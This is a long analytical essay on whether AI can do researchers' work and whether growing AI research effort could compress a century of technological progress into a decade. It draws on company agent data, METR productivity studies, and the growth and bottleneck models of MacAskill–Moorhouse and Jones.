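One comparison relevant to transformative AI is between this century and others. Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history. If humanity's past and future together span at least 1,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky argues that this century is far from random, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. By his own estimate, though, other evidence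 would still have to account for a difference of about a hundredfold.

Karnofsky argues that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run, so the steady growth of the past 200 years could be a "blip" that ends when technology restores the feedback loop. He holds this view loosely, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration.

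The reply is better support for the possibility of another acceleration than for a forecast of one. Even if the industrial revolution was a single jump, growth did once rise far above anything in the previous record, despite having been steady until then. But one jump is weak evidence of how likely the next one is, or when it might come. The steady record makes Karnofsky himself especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

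## Whether AI can do the work of researchers

AI can cause a transformative acceleration only if it can do most of the tasks that make up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides the development of AI into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Other sciences have similar phases, though running an experiment may mean growing cells instead of starting a program. By late 2026, AI did much of the building and running in fields where the experiment is a program, but it did far less of the deciding about what to work on.

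Cunningham and colleagues define AI as able to automate research once it can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. Premise 1 is weaker, because it could hold even if AI did most research tasks but still needed people for the rest.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

The fullest records come from AI companies, whose researchers hand work to coding agents, programs that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI looked at requests its own researchers had made during their work and used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. In the September analysis, which excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

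Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents completed work on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

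These percentages are harder to interpret than exam results. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise because they have learned which jobs suit an agent, or fall because they trust better agents with harder jobs. There is also no human score for comparison, and a colleague given the same hurried request might fail too.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies a stricter standard by estimating the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmark tasks being tidier than real ones, because a program has to be able to mark the answers.

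How much this matters depends on whether someone catches the failures. A researcher who can spot a bad result quickly loses little by trying an agent on a three-hour job that it will probably fail. But research is a chain of tasks. If a project takes ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody catches the errors, it succeeds only about one time in nine. Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to how far agents could get alone than to how useful they are under supervision.

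Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives every new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Its model achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that real training runs will become 52 times faster. The exercise is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

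A more open-ended project concerned whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

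### Choosing what to work on

That last qualification applies to most of the evidence. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that in November the company asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one said that an idea had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

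Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the AI's suggestion as better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

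The improvement is probably real, but the scores themselves are weak evidence of how the models compare with people overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could often suggest a way out of a mistake, but they were not yet better than people at directing the research.

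Anthropic offers two replies to the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most. The first is that brilliant new ideas come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The second is that even if AI never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

Both points support premise 1 as worded, since choosing problems is a small share of a researcher's tasks. They are less convincing about how much research effort AI adds. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises the standard growth model for treating enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development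 of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. Adding millions of agents increases the amount of work done, but not the share of tasks AI can do.

### Physics and mathematics

Outside AI research, the strongest results come from fields where the work consists of reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

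Progress here has been fast. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions but only 25% on questions meant to resemble real research. TheoPhysEval does not entirely close the gap between test questions and real research, because its problems are well defined, with someone having already worked out which quantity was worth calculating and what would count as an answer.

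AI has solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results. One was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length, and the assumption was that no method could do substantially better. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which has no practical use but disproves the assumption. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

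The following month, Khanna, Putterman and Song presented a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the smallest total length. The algorithm is deterministic (it makes no random choices), and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof.

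In both proofs, the AI supplied the central ideas and humans checked and tidied up the work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only carries out other people's ideas. But the problems were famous ones that generations of researchers had already judged important, and a proof is either valid or not, so nobody needed much taste to recognise success.

Famous proofs also come without a list of the failures. When OpenAI published examples of scientists working with GPT-5 in 2025, it called them curated illustrations, not a systematic sample, and warned that the model sometimes followed unproductive lines of reasoning unless an expert corrected it. The proofs of 2026 are far more impressive, but they too are successes that someone chose to publish. They are better evidence than TheoPhysEval of how far AI can go, but worse evidence of how reliable it is, because TheoPhysEval's results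 include every problem.

### Laboratory work

Reasoning is only part of drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, which is fast for the industry. Chemists still had to make the molecules, and biologists had to test them in cells and animals. The drug, rentosertib, then needed human trials. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported one in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity improved in the group on the highest dose and declined slightly in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but a trial that small cannot establish that a drug works, and larger ones take years.

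Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Later models may help more, and trained scientists may make better use of them. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a model that can answer questions about biology can also get an experiment done.

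Premise 1 is therefore much closer to being true in some fields than in others. In theoretical physics and mathematics, AI can already do most of the solving once someone has posed the problem. In AI research, it can do much of the engineering because the experiments run on computers. In biology and medicine, AI can propose targets and molecules, but a large share of the tasks requires physical work by people or by robots that can replace them.

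### From completed tasks to faster research

Even where AI can do a task, using it does not necessarily speed up the work. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who were working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

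That result came from tools that are now long out of date. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that returning programmers finished about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though the margins of error for both included no effect. METR suspected that these figures were too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Recruiting people to work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful.

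The 2025 trial showed how badly people judged their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

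The amount of code produced is another inflated measure of AI's effect. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a discussion of that figure started by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code had needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding would have no more than doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the additional code needs less thought or adds less value. Anthropic reports that its staff now build exploratory tools and fix old faults that they would otherwise have left alone. Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck.

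Infobae's *Los costos ocultos de delegar en la IA* (2026) describes a study of four accounting firms that used AI to prepare about 7,000 tax returns. The study found that doing tasks faster did not always bring comparable gains for the firm. Someone still had to specify the work, check it and answer for any mistakes.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which avoids asking them to estimate their own speed. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If they are right, the remaining 60% with agents would do about as much as the whole team without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is still a guess about a hypothetical trade, but it is far below a factor of 12.

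METR reached a similar figure by looking at results. From August to October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace exactly doubled, that share alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

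The estimate is uncertain, though. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

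A doubling would still be a large effect for a technology that mostly assists people rather than working alone. But it is far less than the tenfold acceleration forecasters have in mind, and it comes from the field where AI faces the fewest physical obstacles.

Better data would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies and outsiders could track, though it does not collect the figures itself. Some measures concern the organisation as a whole. If AI were replacing researchers, for example, computing should take up a growing share of research spending, and the number of human researchers might fall. Time-tracking software could show whether people had moved from writing code to checking it.

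The most direct of the proposed tests is a trial comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did best, people would be adding little. If the mixed teams did best, the reason would matter, because people might be correcting the AI's mistakes or simply doing a separate part of the work. The choice of tasks could also decide the outcome, since well-defined work that agents can do in parallel favours AI alone, while long, ambiguous projects favour collaboration. A trial using only well-defined, parallel tasks would provide little evidence of whether AI could run a research programme.

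## How growing AI research effort could compress a century of progress into a decade

A tenfold acceleration of technology as a whole is a much bigger change than a doubling of the pace of research at one AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for it by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do multiplies every year. Once AI does as much research as people do, it should therefore soon do vastly more. They conclude that the decade after that would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress.

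### Counting AI researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as all the thinking useful for research that AI systems are doing at a given time. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much. AI research effort equals human research effort when adding AI has the same effect as doubling the number of human researchers.

The forecast doesn't specify how many computer chips equal one researcher. It starts when AI research effort matches human research effort, whenever that happens, so it depends only on how fast AI effort grows afterwards. The forecast calculates that growth by multiplying two estimates. Inference compute, the computing power available for running trained models, is estimated to grow 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency, meaning how many copies of an equally capable model the same computing power can run, is estimated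 to grow tenfold a year. Together, these would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold each year, provided that research keeps its share of the computing power.

The tenfold figure is based mainly on prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the figure with trends in training. Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these increased effective training compute more than tenfold a year. They assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability.

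One of their notes gives a less favourable conversion for language models, in which effective training compute has to quadruple to halve the running cost. Efficiency would then improve only about 3.2-fold a year, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold a year.

At such rates, the initial number of AI researchers hardly matters. If 100,000 AI researchers multiplied 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in less than a year and a half. At 5-fold a year, they would do so in just under three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because developers can also use the gains to make each AI researcher smarter.

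For the decade after parity, however, the paper's conservative scenario assumes that AI research effort grows only 5-fold a year. In this scenario, a lack of electric power has stopped training runs from growing, better algorithms raise efficiency 2.5-fold a year, and inference compute doubles every year. Over ten years, this multiplies research effort about ten-million-fold. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold, which does not match these components.) In the aggressive scenario, AI that improves its own software helps keep growth at 25-fold a year, which multiplies research effort a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

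### The 600-fold requirement

MacAskill and Moorhouse model how research effort produces technological progress with the standard idea production function, g = R^λ ÷ A^β, where g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and A is the level of technology. They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, who lowered their estimate of β from 3.1 when they allowed for toe-stepping (researchers duplicating each other's work). If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that pace multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5.

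Fitting the same improvement into a decade takes two increases in effort:

1. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, to 12.5%. Because of toe-stepping, this takes more than ten times the effort. R^0.75 is ten times as large when R is 21.5 times as large.
2. Technology now improves ten times as fast, so discoveries also get harder ten times as fast. To keep up, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.

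Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620. This assumes effort jumps at the start. If it grows smoothly, it has to end up higher, because the first years contribute little. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would need to grow about 100% a year, or a thousandfold over the decade. An exact solution in continuous time gives about 120% a year, or 2,700-fold.

Both figures are far smaller than ten million. In the conservative scenario, they calculate, technology ends the decade about 50 times better, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present pace. The continuous-time solution gives about 280 years. But by their estimate, ten thousand times the effort needed for a century of progress yields only about three times as much progress.

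The table starts from the 280 years and makes one assumption at a time less favourable.

| Change to the conservative scenario | Growth of effort per year | Progress in the decade, in years at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 280 |
| λ is 0.5 instead of 0.75 | 5-fold | 160 |
| β is 4.8 instead of 2.4 | 5-fold | 150 |
| Efficiency stops improving | 2-fold | 80 |
| Each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate | 5-fold | 40 |

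The second row is somewhat too pessimistic, because past growth mainly determines the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.5 therefore implies a β of about 1.6, which gives 220 years. Neither change to the exponents brings the total below a century. The last row instead changes the shape of the formula, which reduces the total far more.

### Newer growth rates

Two estimates from Epoch AI put growth in computing power above the 2.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *AI chip production*, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size at 3.4-fold a year.

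The evidence on efficiency looks weaker, and estimates based on prices vary widely. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. A later Epoch newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), argues that those data are a poor guide, partly because they leave out models that reason at length before answering. Its own very rough estimate is 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

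Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. Cheaper chips also add to the growth in computing power, so multiplying the price decline by that growth counts them twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes both effects and finds that algorithms alone improve efficiency about 3-fold a year. Combined with the 3.4-fold growth in capacity, this means AI research effort would grow about 10-fold a year, which is well below 25-fold but still twice the rate in the conservative scenario.

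It is less certain how long such growth can last. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The 2025 paper used 3-fold. But much of the improvement may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Efficiency gains might therefore stall in the conservative scenario, which assumes that training runs have stopped growing. The decade would then produce roughly 80 years of progress.

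The scenario's assumption that inference compute doubles every year is also less cautious than it sounds, because it implies a thousandfold increase over ten years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for a decade, each dollar would buy about 54 times as much compute, and spending would still have to rise about 19-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to 1% of world output, so it would have to reach nearly a fifth of today's output. That may be possible, but only after AI has made the economy much larger.

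If spending instead only kept pace with an economy growing at 3% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. With algorithmic efficiency still improving 2.5-fold a year, the formula would give about 220 years of progress in the decade, so the forecast of a century would hold despite the sharp slowdown in spending. If efficiency stalled as well, the formula would give about 40 years. Without efficiency gains, progress would fall short of a century even if computing power doubled every year.

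### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar forecast without using a growth formula. He predicts that AI will let biology and medicine achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei lists factors that would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, and human laws and habits. He then judges how far a very large number of brilliant researchers could work around each. His main evidence is that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broadly useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Small groups made many of these discoveries, and some could have come years earlier. He infers that more talent could produce them at least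 ten times as often.

A judgement like this is hard to test because it has no exponent that a critic could change. But it does account for the time that experiments need, which the formula leaves out. Amodei thinks that some experiments have to follow others and that each takes a certain time, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year. Under the formula, enough research effort could produce that much progress in a week.

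The two forecasts also differ on medicine, despite their similar numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse name drug development as one of the slower fields, while Amodei predicts a tenfold acceleration for biology and medicine as a whole. If he is right, their average across all fields is probably too low, and if they are right about drug development, he is probably too optimistic about medicine.

### Many copies of one mind

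Both forecasts depend on many AI researchers being useful together. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that copies of one model share its biases. If a million copies favour the same wrong hypothesis, running more won't help. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

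Such duplication lowers λ in the formula. With β at 2.4, the conservative scenario would produce less than a century of progress if λ fell below about 0.37. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would speed progress up by only 29%. Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers, so a value that low is possible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think λ may be higher for AI than for people. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent toe-stepping among humans occurs because the most able people become researchers first, so expanding the profession lowers average ability. This wouldn't happen with copies of an AI, since the millionth is as able as the first. The argument is a good answer to one explanation of diminishing returns, but it doesn't address duplicated work, which should be worse among identical copies than among people with different educations and temperaments.

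MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that the gains could go into smarter AI instead of more copies. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with strong players suggesting options. The example supports the idea that greater ability can be worth a huge number of extra people, but it also supports Tadepalli's objection to treating enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. A forecast based on smarter AI would need an estimate of how quickly ability grows beyond the human level, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give.

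Trammell himself expects the lack of variety to be temporary. Developers can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains, so teams of AI researchers could eventually be more diverse than human teams.

### A formula far outside its data

Bloom and colleagues estimated the exponents from an economy in which research effort rose about twentyfold over about 80 years. The conservative scenario applies those exponents to a ten-million-fold rise over ten years. The formula assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much effort there already is.

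Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. At any given time, only so much research effort can be used productively. Better tools can raise that limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

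MacAskill and Moorhouse, in a note that credits Trammell, try a formula in which returns to effort shrink much faster. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by about 1.7 under the standard formula, but adds only a fixed amount, about half of today's growth rate, under the alternative. The two formulas give the same result for a small change in effort today and diverge only when effort rises far above its present level, so slow historical growth does little to help choose between them.

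With the alternative formula and without fishing out, they find that a ten-million-fold rise in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is included. The case is weaker still because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Over the whole ten years, the alternative formula yields about 70 years of progress without fishing out and about 40 with it.

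Forty years of progress in ten would still be a fourfold acceleration, larger than any in the modern record. Trammell, too, thinks that automating research will probably cause a technology explosion, and his doubts are mostly about its timing. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The results would be a better guide to which formula to use than more data on human researchers.

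MacAskill and Moorhouse account separately for the cost and slowness of physical experiments by raising the required effort tenfold, to 10,000 times the starting level. That margin helps little if the formula has the wrong mathematical form.

### Whether the effort goes to research

The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power goes to research rather than to chatbots, advertising or video. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research keeps a constant share. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, including those that choose what people see on social media.

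Competition for computing power may get fiercer. Epoch AI found that use of AI, measured in tokens, has been growing about 10-fold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to serve it. A company short of chips can earn money immediately by selling access to its models, while a discovery may take years to pay off and may benefit competitors as much as the company that made it.

There are signs that research can compete with other uses for AI computing power. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went neither to serving users nor to training runs for its models. That leaves mainly experiments, which are research, but on AI itself, and they use computing power that could otherwise run AI researchers. Outside the AI companies, the use of AI in research is spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports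 that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Even if research's share of computing power fell by nine tenths over the decade, research effort would rise a million-fold instead of ten-million-fold, and the standard formula would still give about 230 years of progress. How that effort is divided between fields may matter more. If nearly all of it went into AI and mathematics, those fields might advance by centuries while energy, medicine and construction gained much less.

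### What "a century of progress" measures

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress with achievements from 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, penicillin, the internet and new theories of justice. But in their calculation they measure progress by productivity, and a decade could bring comparable discoveries without productivity coming close to the required 3.5-fold rise.

The amount of progress in "a century" also depends on which century is meant. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the pace of the past century, when the number of researchers grew by about 4% a year, but note that population growth, now about 1% and falling, ultimately limits that rate. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, the same formula implies that technology would roughly double by 2125, instead of improving 3.5-fold. Amodei's forecast compares AI with what human biologists would otherwise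 have achieved, so a slower future without AI would make his prediction easier to fulfil, and it could come true even if AI achieved much less in ten years than people did in the last hundred.

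## How bottlenecks limit the speed of research

The growth formula treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else. In a real laboratory, however, a thousand theorists may still have to wait for one centrifuge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones, who also reviewed Davidson's study, replaces the single quantity with a set of tasks that depend on one another.

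In his model, AI's effect on a field of research depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

### Why the slow task matters most

Suppose a laboratory designs new materials and then tests them. Design takes six months and testing takes another six, so the laboratory finishes one material a year. If AI makes design ten times as fast, each material takes 6.6 months and the laboratory works about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes design instantaneous, testing still takes six months, so the laboratory works only twice as fast.

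The laboratory's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its two tasks, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their speeds. With design at 10 and testing at 1, the overall speed is 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 3.2.

| Speed of design, with testing at 1 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
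|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Infinite | No limit | No limit | 2 |

In computing, the same arithmetic is called Amdahl's law. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, speeding up that step can make the program at most 1.5 times as fast. Even if a better chip makes the step instantaneous, the rest of the program still takes two thirds of the original time.

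Jones's formula covers any number of tasks and any strength of bottleneck:

progress = k × Z^φ × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or the survival of cancer patients, and progress is how much Z improves in a year. The constant k sets the units, and φ (phi) determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The output of each task is r, and the exponent θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by changing how these outputs are averaged. When θ is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and at very low values of θ the average depends only on the slowest task.

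Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so a project fails completely if any one task doesn't get done at all. In a San Francisco Fed talk (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), he compared this to a rocket with a thousand parts and no engine.

### How much faster research could get

Amdahl's law doesn't account for a laboratory's ability to move its money. If design becomes free, a laboratory that used to spend half its budget on design can spend that money on testing instead. If that doubles the pace of testing, the laboratory ends up four times as fast rather than twice as fast.

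Jones assumes that research organisations reallocate their money in this way, with a fixed total budget and fixed wages and prices. With a harmonic mean, the maximum speed-up is then 1 ÷ u², where u is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI can't improve. One factor of 1/u comes from Amdahl's law and the other from the money that AI frees up.

In the United States and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending pays for labour, so Jones takes the machine share as one third. If every machine used in research became infinitely good while people kept all their present tasks, u would be two thirds and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Machines ten times better than today's would already provide most of that gain, making progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times better would make it twice as fast.

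But that third also pays for buildings, chemicals, microscopes and particle accelerators, which better software does not replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, u is five sixths and the limit falls to 1.44. That would still matter a great deal in the long run. Jones considers a rise of about the same ratio in productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times at the old rate.

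Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The middle column of the table uses Jones's assumption that all research machines, including telescopes and centrifuges, also become infinitely good. The last column applies the same formula but leaves half of the machine tasks unchanged.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up, all machines infinitely good | Greatest speed-up, half of machine tasks unchanged |
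|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 56 | 11 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Jones uses a tenfold rise in the rate of progress as his threshold for transformative AI. To reach it, AI has to take over 53% of human research tasks. That figure depends on the generous assumption that all the tasks machines already do improve as well. If half of those tasks stay as they are, the figure rises to 78%.

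The more research tasks AI can do, the less it has to improve at them to achieve a given speed-up. In Jones's example, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to become about 100 times better once AI has taken over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times better once it has taken over 80%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A "country of geniuses in a data center" would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks required something other than a computer.

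Widening the range of tasks that machines can do isn't enough on its own either. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today and account for a third of research spending. If they then took over the other half with the same cost advantage over people that they have now, research would be fully automated, but progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

All of these figures describe the first effect of better AI, before fishing out slows progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's target of a century of progress in a decade is more demanding, because it requires research effort to rise at least 620-fold. If Jones's combination of tasks replaces research effort in their formula, and the research budget stays the same, u can be no more than about 4% by the end of the decade. A u of 32% is low enough for an initial tenfold speed-up.

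### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results are sensitive to θ. Again assuming infinitely good machines, AI can produce a tenfold speed-up by taking over 30% of human research tasks if θ is −0.5 instead of −1, but needs to take over 68% if θ is −2. Other economists assume much weaker bottlenecks. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) build on Jones's approach but combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so research effort can grow without limit as AI improves. But if AI did a third of the tasks in their model, it would have to become 1,000 times better at them to raise research effort tenfold.

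Jones takes his value of −1 from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at how research results varied with the people who took part, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the median field. Jones notes that the study compared people rather than machines, though he thinks the same method would work for both.

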